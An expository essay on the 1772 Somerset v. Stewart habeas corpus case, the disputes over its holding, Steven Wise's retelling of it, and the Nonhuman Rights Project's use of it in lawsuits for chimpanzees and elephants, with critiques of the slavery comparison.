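# Somerset v. Stewart, Steven Wise's Though the Heavens May Fall, and the Nonhuman Rights Project's litigation

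## What the court decided in 1772 and how Steven Wise tells it

Somerset v. Stewart is a 1772 English case about James Somerset, an enslaved African whose owner had put him in chains on a ship in the Thames bound for Jamaica, where he was to be sold. The Court of King's Bench, under its chief justice, Lord Mansfield, ordered his release. English and American courts cited or disapproved of the decision for nearly a hundred years. In 2005 the American animal-rights lawyer Steven Wise retold the story in *Though the Heavens May Fall*. The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), which he founded, modelled its lawsuits for chimpanzees and elephants partly on Somerset's case.

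Habeas corpus is a court order requiring whoever holds a prisoner to produce the prisoner and justify the detention in law. The captor's written answer, which gives the grounds for the detention, is called the return. Habeas corpus belongs to the common law, which judges make through decided cases, as distinct from statutes. Positive law is law that some authority has laid down, such as a statute. Wise (2010), in *Legal Personhood and the Nonhuman Rights Project*, defines a legal person as anything with the capacity to hold at least one legal right, whether or not it is human. A legal thing, in his terms, lacks that capacity and exists in law only for the sake of legal persons. On Wise's account, Somerset was a legal thing when he landed in England.

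### The ship, the writ and the return

Slave traders took Somerset from Africa to America as a boy in 1749. The historian George Van Cleve (2006) recounts in *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective* that Charles Stewart, a Scottish merchant and slave trader in Norfolk, Virginia, bought him there. (Van Cleve and many others spell the name Steuart.) Stewart later became a senior customs official, and in 1769 he brought Somerset to England. Somerset served him there for two more years, then left in October 1771. He was free for 56 days before Stewart had him seized and put aboard the *Ann and Mary*, whose captain, John Knowles, was to sell him in Jamaica.

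Somerset had been baptized, and his three godparents, all Londoners, applied to Mansfield for a writ of habeas corpus. They were what lawyers now call third-party petitioners, people who seek the writ for a prisoner who cannot seek it himself. Mansfield issued the writ on 28 November 1771 without first having to decide whether Somerset was a slave.

Mansfield had been trying for some time not to settle that question for anyone. Earlier in 1771 he had presided over the trial of Robert Stapylton for attempting to ship another African, Thomas Lewis, out of the country. He said at the trial that nobody had ever "solemnly determined" whether masters could hold people as property in England, and that he would rather nobody did. The jury convicted Stapylton, but Mansfield refused to punish him. He turned down the last request for judgment on the morning of the day he issued Somerset's writ.

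Captain Knowles set out the owner's case in his return. He stated that Virginia and Jamaica authorised the slave trade and treated slaves as goods, and that Stewart had bought Somerset and never freed him. According to the return, Stewart had come to England on business, always meaning to go back, and when Somerset left his service without consent, Stewart put him on the ship to be held until it sailed. Courts of the time generally had to accept the facts in a return, so the argument would be only about whether those facts gave a lawful reason for holding Somerset.

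Both sides wanted a ruling. The legal historian William Wiecek, whom Van Cleve cites, found that West Indian slaveholders controlled and paid for the defence, and a newspaper reported in May 1772 that they had made Stewart promise not to settle. Somerset's barristers worked without pay. They were backed by Granville Sharp, a self-taught lawyer and campaigner who had been bringing similar cases since the 1760s.

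### The arguments

Capel Lofft took notes in court, and his report, *Somerset against Stewart* (1772), is the version lawyers usually quote. It starts with the second round of argument, when Francis Hargrave, a junior barrister, spoke for Somerset.

Hargrave asked only whether slavery was lawful in England and did not attack it in the colonies. He argued that the only kind of bondage English law had known was villeinage, the old serfdom of the manor. A lord had to prove villeinage by immemorial usage, it had long since died out, and no new kind of bondage could lawfully replace it. He added that Stewart could not rely on an agreement to serve for life, since English law would probably not enforce one even if Somerset had made it. Hargrave also argued that because Somerset was liable to all the penalties of English law while he lived under it, he had a right to its protection.

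His colleague Alleyne supplied the theory that slavery is a "municipal" relation, meaning that the law of a particular place creates it. Unlike a natural relation, which goes with people wherever they travel, a municipal relation ends when they reach a country without such a law. Mansfield and his fellow judges liked this distinction and illustrated it with marriage. They said a marriage properly made in one country is valid in every country, but the powers over children that come with it vary from place to place.

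Serjeant Davy, who opened and closed for Somerset, made a practical version of the same argument. He pointed out that in Virginia, Stewart could have cut off part of Somerset's foot for running away. No English judge would allow that in London. But if the judges rejected the master's powers, it was hard to see what remained of the Virginian status that Stewart was asking them to respect.

James Wallace, for Stewart, answered that no English law forbade slavery. He said villeins had been slaves in all but name, and that some remained under Elizabeth I. English judges had sometimes let owners sue for the value of a slave in trover, the action for goods that someone else had taken. Wallace could also cite the Yorke–Talbot opinion.

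The slaveholders' best authority was an informal opinion from 1729. A group of merchants and planters had asked the government's two law officers, Philip Yorke and Charles Talbot, whether slaves became free by coming to Britain or by baptism. They answered no to both, and added that a master could lawfully compel a slave to go back to the plantations. They gave this answer after dinner at Lincoln's Inn, according to the entry "English Common Law, Slavery and" in the *Encyclopaedia of Blacks in European History and Culture* (2008), so it never had the standing of a judgment. Mansfield made the same point from the bench, remarking that lawyers at that hour were not known for accuracy. But Yorke later became Lord Chancellor Hardwicke, and in *Pearne v. Lisle* (1749) he repeated the opinion as a judge. The encyclopaedia gives that ruling little weight because nobody printed it until 1790. Van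 Cleve thinks it was the main obstacle in Mansfield's way. Lofft's text supports this view to the extent that it shows Mansfield knew of the ruling, which he cited by date when he gave judgment.

Some judges had taken the opposite view in scattered remarks. Chief Justice Holt had declared in 1701 that a black person became free on entering England, and Lord Northington had said much the same in 1762, but neither remark had settled the matter.

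John Dunning, who had appeared for the African Thomas Lewis the year before, closed for Stewart. He began by saying that there were about 14,000 slaves in England and 166,914 in Jamaica, each worth some £50. Then he asked for much less than Wallace had. He disclaimed any right to kill Somerset or, he joked, to eat him. He argued only for a right to Somerset's service for life, noting that English law already made apprentices and soldiers serve without much regard to their consent. Van Cleve reads the speech as a signal to the judges that the planters could accept losing Somerset but feared a ruling on grounds that would unsettle the value of slaves in the Caribbean.

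### What Mansfield said in May, and what he decided in June

Popular accounts tend to merge two of Mansfield's statements. The book's publisher, Hachette Book Group, for example, presents "Let Justice be done, though the Heavens may fall" as his reply to the defenders of slavery. He did say it, in Latin (*fiat justitia, ruat coelum*), but in May, at the end of argument, while urging both sides to settle.

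Mansfield told the parties that he had seen five or six such cases end by agreement and had strongly recommended the same here. If they insisted on a judgment, the court would give one, and neither compassion nor inconvenience would decide it. He then discussed the inconvenience at some length. Setting 14,000 or 15,000 people free at once by a solemn opinion was, he said, "much disagreeable in the effects it threatens." At £50 a head, the owners stood to lose more than £700,000. He also asked what would happen to the freed people's wages and their settlement (their claim on a parish for poor relief). Stewart could end the matter by freeing Somerset. If the merchants thought the question important enough, they could apply to Parliament, which was the best and perhaps the only way to settle it for the future. The merchants did so within days, but the attempt failed on procedure.

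In context, the famous line is closer to a warning than a rallying cry. Mansfield was telling the parties that he would rather not rule, and that they might not like the ruling if he did.

Mansfield gave judgment on 22 June 1772, in about two hundred words by Van Cleve's estimate. In Lofft's version, he recited the return and said that the only question was whether the cause it gave was sufficient. If it was, Somerset must go back to the captain; otherwise he must be freed. Stewart had held him in order to sell him abroad, and "so high an act of dominion" needed the support of the law of the country where he did it. In an often quoted passage, Mansfield said that no moral or political reasoning could introduce slavery, which was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law." He could find no English law that allowed or approved what Stewart had done, "and therefore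 the black must be discharged."

### Why the holding is in dispute

Most recent historians think Mansfield decided only that a master could not use force to take a slave out of the country. Many people at the time read the decision more broadly, reasoning that slavery needed positive law, that England had none, and that every slave in England was therefore free. When a black slave came before John Wilkes, sitting as a magistrate in 1774, Wilkes discharged him and advised him to sue his master for fourteen years' wages.

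Nobody has found an official text of the judgment, and Wise counts at least eight versions. The legal historian James Oldham compared five of them and preferred a manuscript that goes back to a young barrister, John Balguy. Van Cleve prefers a detailed report that several newspapers printed within days, partly because the Barbados planters' agent, Samuel Estwick, relied on it even while attacking the decision. These two versions mostly agree, but they differ over whether Mansfield said that "courts of justice" could not introduce slavery by reasoning, and over whether the man whom a master may not carry off to be sold was a "slave" or a "servant." The shorter press notices differed more. The *Manchester Mercury* reported Mansfield as saying that every slave brought into England ought to be free, while other papers reported only that a master could not force a slave onto a ship.

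Lofft's report is inconsistent. He opens by placing Stewart in Virginia, then has Mansfield recite a return that places him in Jamaica at the time of the purchase. But careless reporting doesn't explain the whole dispute. Even in Lofft, the "act of dominion" that Mansfield condemns is holding a man for sale abroad, which fits the narrow reading well enough, while the sentence about positive law goes far beyond what he needed to decide that point.

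Van Cleve's case for the narrow reading begins with what Mansfield left out. Davy and Hargrave had asked him to hold that arrival in England frees a slave, citing Holt and Northington. Mansfield could have adopted either authority in a sentence, but he used neither. He had also said in May that he disliked the prospect of 14,000 people being freed at once with claims for back pay.

Mansfield's later comments also support a narrow reading of the decision. In 1779 he told Thomas Hutchinson, a former governor of Massachusetts, that the case had not freed England's slaves. In 1785 Charlotte Howe, a black woman whom a Captain Howe had brought to England as a slave, sought poor relief from the parish of Thames Ditton. Mansfield ruled against her and explained that Somerset's case "only determined that a Master cannot by force carry his Slave out of England." This remark would be weak evidence by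 itself, because Mansfield made it thirteen years after the decision and had reasons to play the decision down. But Van Cleve found a manuscript report of the hearing in which counsel on both sides took for granted that Howe had been either a slave or in forced service while in England, and neither seems to have thought that Somerset's case had changed that.

Van Cleve names the historian William Cotter as the prominent exception to this narrow reading, since Cotter reads the decision as emancipation. Van Cleve himself thinks the case was important despite its narrow holding. Earlier English judges had treated slavery as a common law question about property. Mansfield made it depend on positive law everywhere, in the colonies as well as in England, so legislatures could now abolish slavery as well as authorize it. Wiecek thought Mansfield had his large effect on American law without realizing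 it. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield knew what he was doing, and *Harrison v. Evans*, decided five years earlier, is good evidence for his view. In that case Mansfield had used the same argument against religious persecution, saying that reason could never justify it and that "it can only stand upon positive law."

The ruling's practical results for black people in England were uneven. In 1799 a court refused habeas corpus to John Hamlet and returned him to a Jamaica trader. As late as 1823 a Mrs Allen took Grace Jones back to Antigua against her will, which even the narrowest version of the ruling forbade. Nicholas Guyatt writes in *Humdrum Selfishness*, in the London Review of Books, that the decision may not have ended slavery but persuaded many people, including planters, that it had.

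American judges in the free states relied on the broad sentence. The leading example is *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), in which abolitionists in Boston sought habeas corpus for Med, a girl of about six whom a New Orleans slaveholder had brought on a family visit. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, reasoned from Somerset's case that slavery was contrary to natural right and rested on local positive law. Massachusetts had no such law, so an owner who chose to bring a slave there could not hold her or take her away. Shaw excluded runaways from the ruling because the federal Constitution dealt with them separately. New York's highest court later reached a similar result in *Lemmon v. People* (1860).

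### Wise's book

*Though the Heavens May Fall* has the subtitle *The Landmark Trial That Led to the End of Human Slavery*. Wise presumably chose the word "human" deliberately, since he had already published two books arguing for the legal rights of animals. He promises in the preface to tell "how an invisible man became visible and how that changed the world." He means that Somerset was invisible to the law. Wise argues that judges in civil cases see only legal persons, because only persons exist in law for their own benefit. Somerset came before Mansfield as a thing and left as a person, and this "legal transubstantiation," as Wise later called it, marked the beginning of the end of human slavery.

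Wise claims that Somerset became a person and that the end of slavery began with his case. Even the narrow reading of the holding supports personhood in Wise's sense, which requires only the capacity to hold one right, because it gave Somerset a right not to be shipped abroad for sale. It is less clear that he had been a mere thing the day before. On Van Cleve's account, English law had for decades kept slaves in "near slavery", in which masters had a great deal of power over them but could not brutalise them as they pleased. Thomas Lewis had testified in Mansfield's court in 1771, and a jury had convicted the man who tried to ship him away. The change of June 1772 therefore looks more like part of a gradual change than a sudden one. Wise's second claim depends on what other people later made of the case, and some critics say the book overstates that.

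Wise tells the story as a courtroom drama, in places hour by hour. He starts with Sharp's chance meeting in 1765 with Jonathan Strong, a young man whose master had beaten him nearly to death, and follows Sharp through the cases that led up to Somerset's. He acknowledges the problem with the sources, writing that the legend of the judgment has "a Rashomon-like quality," a reference to the film in which each witness tells a different story.

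The book had readers well beyond animal law. The historian George M. Fredrickson reviewed it for The New York Review of Books, and the novelist Marilynne Robinson reviewed it for the New York Times on 9 January 2005. The blog post *Ending The British Slave Trade, 1807* (2012) reproduces Robinson's review. She began with the old saying that the air of England is too pure for a slave to breathe, which tradition attributes to Mansfield "in principle if not verbatim," though in Lofft's report only the barristers use it. In *Heaven Held*, a review for January Magazine, Monica Stark (2006) praised Wise for making a tangled subject clear. She also wrote that the trial had liberated 15,000 slaves in England, the reading most historians now reject.

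David Neff, who reviewed the book for Christianity Today in April 2005, recommended the courtroom chapters but objected to Wise's portrait of Sharp as harsh, moralistic and "a religious bigot." Neff argued that Sharp's hostility to Catholics and Quakers was ordinary for his time, and suggested that religious fervour like his might be the best motivation for reform.

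## How the Nonhuman Rights Project built its lawsuits on the case

Wise began planning lawsuits for animals ten years before his book on Somerset came out. In 1995 he founded the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights and told the US tax authorities that within ten years it would go to court to win fundamental rights for chimpanzees, bonobos and perhaps others. The center became the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) in 2012 and did not file its first petition until 2 December 2013. *Steven Wise Tribute, Part III* (Stein, Price-Wise and Choplin, 2024) sets out the strategy. The three were the NhRP's litigation director, president and communications director, and they wrote a few months after Wise's death, so the account is admiring.

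### The Somerset model

The NhRP's plan, the Somerset model for short, is to use common law habeas corpus to ask a court to recognise one right of one captive being that is not yet a legal person. In practice, a petition often covers several animals with the same owner. The NhRP petitions as a third party, as Somerset's godparents did. To order the captor to justify the detention, the judge need only assume, without deciding, that a chimpanzee could have a right to liberty. The NhRP does not ask the judge to declare the chimpanzee a legal person at this stage. The court decides whether the chimpanzee has the right at the hearing that follows.

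Stein and colleagues take this assumption from Somerset's case, in which Mansfield issued the writ nearly seven months before he ruled. In New York, the NhRP asked for an order to show cause, which requires the captor to explain in court why the prisoner should not go free. State rules allow such an order when the petitioner does not demand that the prisoner be produced in court, so no one had to bring the chimpanzees.

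The claim rests on the common law right to bodily liberty. In its early chimpanzee cases, the NhRP argued that the wrong was holding the chimpanzees at all. It alleged no breach of any animal welfare statute and told the courts it was not seeking better conditions. This gave up the easier argument, since some of the cages were plainly grim, but it also meant that an owner could not answer the petition by showing that he had obeyed the welfare laws.

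Wise wanted a state's highest court to do for an animal what Mansfield had done for Somerset. That court has the final say over the state's common law, so a win before a trial judge would have been only a step toward that goal.

### Why Wise started with personhood

In his classes Wise drew a four-level "Animal Rights Pyramid" with legal personhood at the base. The second level is the rights that a person holds. The third is a private right of action, a rule in a statute, constitution, treaty or the common law that lets the plaintiff sue over the particular wrong. The federal Animal Welfare Act gives nobody such a right, but the Endangered Species Act gives one to "any person." At the top is standing, which in federal court requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can probably remedy.

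Wise complained that judges kept starting with the question of standing. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a federal appeals court remarked that animals have many legal rights and then held that whales and dolphins had no standing to sue under the statutes in question. A Massachusetts court had earlier ruled against a dolphin named Kama in much the same way. Wise thought neither court should have reached standing. In his view, a chimpanzee in a tiny cage has obviously been injured by someone, but it lacks the capacity to have any legal right, so a judge can end its case because of its species alone.

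This scheme also explains the choice of bodily liberty. Some theorists hold that a being can have a claim only if it can understand the claim and choose to assert it. Wise replied that even if they are right, freedom from confinement is an immunity, a protection against what others may do to you. The holder of an immunity doesn't need to understand anything, and a third party can enforce the immunity through habeas corpus.

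The NhRP's lawyers now tend to argue in the opposite order. Davis (2026), in *Our Case for Elephant Rights in Hawai‘i Continues*, writes that "person" is a status that follows from having a right, so if two elephants have a right to liberty, they are already persons. This is consistent with Wise's definition, but the order matters in court because a judge who asks first about personhood can settle the matter with a dictionary definition, as several have, while a judge who asks first whether an elephant has a right to liberty has to look at some evidence about elephants.

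### Autonomy, and the experts

Wise argued that dignity is enough to give a being fundamental rights, and that autonomy is enough to give it dignity. He called autonomy "sufficient" and not "necessary" because requiring it would deny rights to human beings who lack it. His standard example was Beth, a ten-month-old girl in an irreversible coma. Her case reached the highest court of Massachusetts in 1992, and the judges said that she did not need cognitive ability to have basic liberties.

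Wise also used Beth's case against his opponents. He asked his students to picture a human body that could breathe and digest but do nothing else, and then to add only qualities that a lawyer could prove in court until they were willing to call it a legal person. Wise said he had come across many assertions that being human was enough by itself, but never an argument for it. The NhRP does not have to win that dispute, though, because if autonomy is sufficient, a chimpanzee can qualify as a legal person without anyone else losing that status.

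The NhRP chose its first clients from among great apes, elephants and cetaceans because it thought science had shown that these animals were autonomous. To prove this in court, it files affidavits from scientists, who define autonomy as directing one's own behaviour through an internal cognitive process rather than by reflex. Justice Barbara Jaffe (2015) summarised the affidavits about chimpanzees in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*. The experts said that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors and photographs, reflect on their own behaviour, use sign language, play imaginary games and become depressed when a member of their group dies.

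### Choosing New York

By 2010 about fifty people were doing research for the project, half of them on the law of the fifty states. Wise wrote then of two dozen legal issues to check in each state. Stein and colleagues list six of the questions:

1. Does the state recognise common law habeas corpus?
2. Does its common law incorporate *Somerset v. Stewart*?
3. If there is a habeas corpus statute, is it clearly procedural, with no effect on who may use the writ?
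4. Can an unrelated third party clearly petition for the prisoner?
5. Does the state treat autonomy, liberty and equality as supreme common law values?
6. Can the prisoner appeal if the judge denies the petition?

New York seemed to meet most of these criteria. Its highest court, the Court of Appeals, had said in 1875 that the writ did not depend on any statute and that the legislature could not curtail it. The state's procedural rules let a prisoner, or anyone "acting on his behalf," petition for the writ. The NhRP also told Jaffe that it had filed in New York after learning that three of the seven chimpanzees it knew of there had recently died. It drew hope, too, from a state law that lets people leave money in trust for a pet, which it took as a sign that New York already treated some animals as persons for some purposes.

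In *Lemmon v. People* (1860), New York's highest court relied heavily on Somerset's case when it ruled for the freedom of slaves brought into the state, including five children. According to the NhRP, none of them was a legal person when a judge issued the writ of habeas corpus. The NhRP could therefore argue from a New York precedent and did not have to persuade a trial judge in Gloversville that a 1772 English ruling should matter.

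### Tommy, Kiko, and Hercules and Leo

The NhRP filed three nearly identical petitions for four chimpanzees within a few days in December 2013. Tommy lived alone in a cage in a shed on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo were young males at Stony Brook University, where researchers had been using them since 2010 to study how chimpanzees move. All three trial judges refused to order the captors to answer the petitions.

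The appeal courts gave different reasons for upholding the refusals. In Tommy's case, judges in Albany held in 2014 that legal persons have duties as well as rights, and that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. In Kiko's case, judges in Rochester did not decide whether a chimpanzee could be a legal person. They said habeas corpus was the wrong remedy because the NhRP wanted Kiko moved to a sanctuary rather than released.

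Hercules and Leo's case never had a proper appeal. Stein and colleagues write that the NhRP made a strategic decision not to appeal, but according to Jaffe's opinion, it did try. The opinion says the appeal court dismissed the case because there was no right to appeal an order made without notice to the other side. The sixth question on the NhRP's list was therefore harder to answer than it looked. State rules let the NhRP file again elsewhere, and it took the case to Manhattan, where it came before Jaffe.

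In April 2015 Jaffe signed an order to show cause. Wise's *That's One Small Step for a Judge, One Giant Leap* describes it as requiring the university to give "a legally sufficient reason" for detaining the two chimpanzees. Captain Knowles had to give such a reason for detaining Somerset in his return. According to Stein and colleagues, the order was the first time an American court had applied habeas corpus law to an animal.

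Jaffe described her order more cautiously, writing that she had signed it "without granting a writ of habeas corpus." She had kept in mind the NhRP's point that she did not need to decide first whether Hercules and Leo were persons. But she said she signed it because earlier judges had heard only one side, and she treated the order as discretionary. The NhRP got the hearing that its model calls for, though Jaffe did not say that the law required her to hold one.

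At the hearing on 27 May 2015, a lawyer from the state attorney general's office represented the university. The university objected that the NhRP had no substantial relationship with the chimpanzees and so could not sue for them. Jaffe rejected this because the statute puts no limit on who may petition for a prisoner. The university also wanted her to decide whether chimpanzees were persons before she considered whether the case belonged in Manhattan, but she refused.

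She ruled against the NhRP on 29 July 2015, holding that the Albany decision in Tommy's case bound her. She added that efforts to win rights for chimpanzees were understandable and that "some day they may even succeed." The *Case Summary* (2023) by A-LAW, a British animal-law group, treats the hearing as a considerable achievement in itself but concedes that the movement "has not yet had its Somerset v Stewart."

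### Judge Fahey's opinion

The NhRP filed new petitions for Tommy and Kiko, lost again, and asked the Court of Appeals to take the cases. The court refused on 8 May 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with the refusal because these were repeat petitions, but he wrote separately to say that the lower courts were wrong on the merits.

Fahey objected mainly to the argument from duties. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, he pointed out, and nobody doubts that a relative may seek habeas corpus for them. The lower court had replied that these "are still human beings," and Fahey took this to mean that its argument rested on species. He thought courts should ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, not whether it fits the definition of a person. He also thought the lower court had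 misread a 1986 Court of Appeals decision that allows a prisoner to use the writ to obtain a transfer to a different kind of institution.

He stopped short of saying that Tommy and Kiko had the right. He concluded that a chimpanzee may or may not be a "person," but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing." He also admitted that he had struggled with the court's 2015 refusal to hear the two cases. His opinion gave the NhRP much of what it wanted from a high court judge. He based it on moral philosophy and the primatologists' affidavits, and did not cite Somerset.

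The Court of Appeals did hear the NhRP's case for the elephant Happy in 2022, and rejected it over two long dissents.

### Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania

No court has yet freed an animal on an NhRP petition, and since 2020 the group has lost in more states. A Connecticut appeal court ruled against it in 2020. In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court rejected its case for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, whom the NhRP's *Opening Brief* names as Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The court did so partly because the NhRP only wanted to move the elephants from one form of confinement to another. Somerset, by contrast, could walk away in 1772.

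In Michigan, the NhRP petitioned on behalf of seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. Writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) called this "a novel request for a centuries-old remedy" and rejected it. The court refused to make an exception for "intelligent" animals, partly because such an exception would have no natural stopping point, as CBS News reported in *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*. To establish what the common law was, the judges relied on William Blackstone, an English legal writer of the 1760s who had derived human ownership of animals from the Book of Genesis. The NhRP relied on Mansfield's ruling, from almost the same years, to show that the common law could change.

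On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused, in a single sentence, to hear the appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. Justice Elizabeth Welch (2026) was the only judge to write a dissent. She doubted that an eighteenth-century reading of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan law. She also rejected the lower court's argument that chimpanzees are not persons because they cannot enter a social contract, trading some of their liberty for the law's protection. Many people cannot make that trade either, because of age or illness. She retold the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who knew some sign language and signed "KEY OUT" when a researcher asked him his name.

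Welch would have heard the appeal to explore whether the science should change the law, but she did not say that the chimpanzees should go free. She also noted that the legislature could act in any case. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiff-Appellant's Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), filed on 6 August, relies on her dissent and on Michigan's own precedents but does not mention Somerset. The main precedent is a 1960 decision that gave wives a right to sue that the common law had reserved for husbands.

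The NhRP did worse in Pennsylvania, where it petitioned for five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. The trial judge, Mary McGinley, rejected the second step of the Somerset model, seeing no need to put off the question of personhood until a full hearing. She dismissed the case because the habeas statute covers "any person" and an elephant is not one. On 5 October 2026 the state's Superior Court cancelled oral argument and adopted her opinion as its own. *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026) added little beyond the sentence "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." The decision is non-precedential.

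### Hawaii

The NhRP filed a case for Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, in October 2023 and lost in the trial court in March 2024. An intermediate appeal court upheld that decision in January 2026. Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, held that elephants are not "persons," that Hawaii's habeas statute has replaced the common law writ, and that the common law writ covered only persons anyway. The second holding is the most damaging to the NhRP's method because it leaves no common law writ for judges to develop.

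His two colleagues told the NhRP to take its case to the legislature. They did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but judges deciding whether to dismiss a petition assume that the facts in it are true, so the zoo has not yet had to contest the science.

Hiraoka cited the NhRP's earlier losses and relied on the Michigan decision for the claim that only humans were persons at common law. Each published defeat gives later judges another decision to cite. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Reply to Response to Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) answers that civil rights campaigns usually begin with a run of defeats. Same-sex couples, for example, had been losing marriage cases for years before 1993, when Hawaii's Supreme Court became the first state high court to side with them.

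The same brief, dated 18 May 2026, cites Somerset for two points. The first is the familiar threshold argument that a judge should order the zoo to respond if the petition is specific and not frivolous, without first accepting the NhRP's theory. The second is that the common law can grow. The NhRP argues that if judges could only repeat old rulings, Mansfield could not have helped Somerset, since the existing authority was adverse. This second point holds up even on the narrow reading of the 1772 decision, because the decision still contradicted the Yorke–Talbot opinion on sending slaves back to the plantations.

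The NhRP has also changed its emphasis since the New York cases, in which it told judges that conditions did not matter. Davis calls the physical and mental harm of zoo life essential to why the elephants' confinement is illegal. This may make the petition more sympathetic, but it brings the case closer to the welfare claim that the NhRP once carefully avoided.

Hawaii's Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to take the case. By the Nonhuman Rights Project's count, it was only the third state high court to agree to hear a case about an animal's right to liberty. Fahey, who had retired from the bench in 2021, sent the judges a brief in October. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, Fahey (2026) revealed that he had voted to hear Happy's case before he left, and he urged the court to give Mari and Vaigai at least a hearing. He again made his argument without using Somerset.

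The court heard argument on 9 November 2026 in a school theatre in Honolulu, before about 500 high-school students. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*, reports that Davis, arguing for the NhRP, asked the judges to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free. Even a win would only secure a hearing, as Hercules and Leo got in 2015, though this one would have a high court's authority behind it. The court had not yet ruled when Ladao (2026) reported on the case that week in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*.

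## Objections to the comparison with slavery, and the replies

Judges have argued about the comparison with slavery most fully in the case of Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. New York's Court of Appeals decided the case 5–2 in June 2022. Happy was captured in the wild as a calf and came to the zoo in 1977. The zoo put down her companion Grumpy in 2002 after an attack by other elephants, and a later companion, Sammie, died in 2006. Happy then lived alone, separated by a barrier from Patty, the only other elephant left. The NhRP sought habeas corpus and a move to a sanctuary, but did not allege cruelty or a breach of any statute.

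Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* that the writ protects humans "because they are humans," however intelligent or autonomous another species may be. The two dissenters had reasoned from cases about enslaved people and about abused women and children. She called this "an odious comparison with concerning implications."

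Judge Rowan Wilson had opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906 to nearly a quarter of a million people. Wilson said that Benga was a human being and Happy is not, but that both had suffered greatly from a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good. Benga is an odd example for a habeas corpus case, since by Wilson's own account Black ministers won his release by protest, not in court. The example works better as a reminder that the zoo was also sure of itself in 1906, when its director told the mayor that the ministers were after "newspaper notoriety."

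Wilson wanted to send Happy's case back for a hearing on whether she would be better off elsewhere. Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, would have granted the writ at once, because the trial judge had already found that Happy was autonomous.

### Whether Wise oversold Somerset's case

The legal scholar Jessica Eisen, who wants animals to have habeas corpus, makes the most thorough historical criticism of the comparison in *Litigating Animal Captivity* (2022). She argues that Wise exaggerated both what Somerset's case achieved and how typical it was. Wise called the case "paradigmatic" of the writ, but Eisen calls it exceptional. It freed one man, and the historian Paul Halliday, whom she cites, found that no "rush for writs" followed, although thousands of other people were enslaved in England. In America, where legislatures had authorised slavery, the writ did little to disturb it, and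 slaveholders used habeas corpus to enforce their property rights.

Eisen objects in particular to the subtitle of Wise's book, which credits the trial with leading to "the end of human slavery." American slavery ended generations later, in another jurisdiction, after a civil war and the resistance of enslaved people. If anything, she is generous to Wise in agreeing that Mansfield found slavery contrary to English common law, a reading most historians no longer accept.

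This rests on Eisen's general claim that habeas corpus holds a system of confinement to its own rules and so helps make the system look legitimate. One of her examples is the American prison camp at Guantánamo Bay. The US Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners could seek the writ, but judges then found few rights for it to enforce. The appeal court that handled most of the cases sided with the government every time the government contested a prisoner's claim.

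Wilson had read the same pages of Halliday but drew a different lesson from them. He conceded that Mansfield ruled on a narrow basis and that the effect was "incremental, not tidal." He noted that only two enslaved people gained their freedom in habeas proceedings in the year after the ruling, both through settlements. He used these facts to answer the majority, for whom DiFiore had predicted that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society," with petitions against farmers, pet owners and medical researchers. Mansfield had voiced much the same worry before he ruled. Wilson answered that the feared disruption did not come in 1772, and asked whether anyone would now disapprove if it had.

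He also thought that a single case could do more than free one prisoner. Husbands in eighteenth-century England sometimes had disobedient wives locked up in private madhouses. Stories from habeas hearings alarmed the public and helped bring about a 1774 Act regulating the madhouses.

The historical objection therefore weakens Wise's book more than the NhRP's petitions. A lawyer who wants a hearing for one elephant is better off with a precedent that freed one man than with one that ended slavery. Still, Eisen has identified a real tension in the NhRP's position. In its briefs, the NhRP asks judges to consider only Happy, but its wider aim is to change the legal status of animals.

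Eisen still wants animal advocates to use habeas corpus, but in the way many feminist and critical race scholars use rights, as a tool that forces an official answer, without praising the legal system that supplies it. She also proposes that eligibility for the writ depend on whether the animal has a substantial interest in its own liberty. Lawyers would have to prove that the animal feels the burdens of captivity and yearns to be free, not that it resembles a human being. She points out that Happy's petition has pages on abilities such as memory and self-recognition but only one paragraph on how elephants suffer when kept alone in small spaces.

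Eisen's test would change what judges hear about, and the NhRP's change of emphasis in Hawaii is a partial move in that direction. But Eisen admits that the lawyers would still face the hardest step, which is showing that the captivity is unlawful.

### Whether the law already allows the captivity

Under Mansfield's reasoning, Somerset would have been returned to the ship if an English statute had authorised what Stewart did. Eisen doubts that the NhRP can overcome this problem, because legislatures have passed so many laws about captive animals. Federal regulations, for example, require primate cages to hold the animals securely and prevent them from opening the door, which makes little sense unless caging them is lawful. New York bars elephants from entertainment acts but exempts accredited zoos. In DiFiore's view, statutory law authorised Happy's confinement, and the zoo had by all indications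 complied with it.

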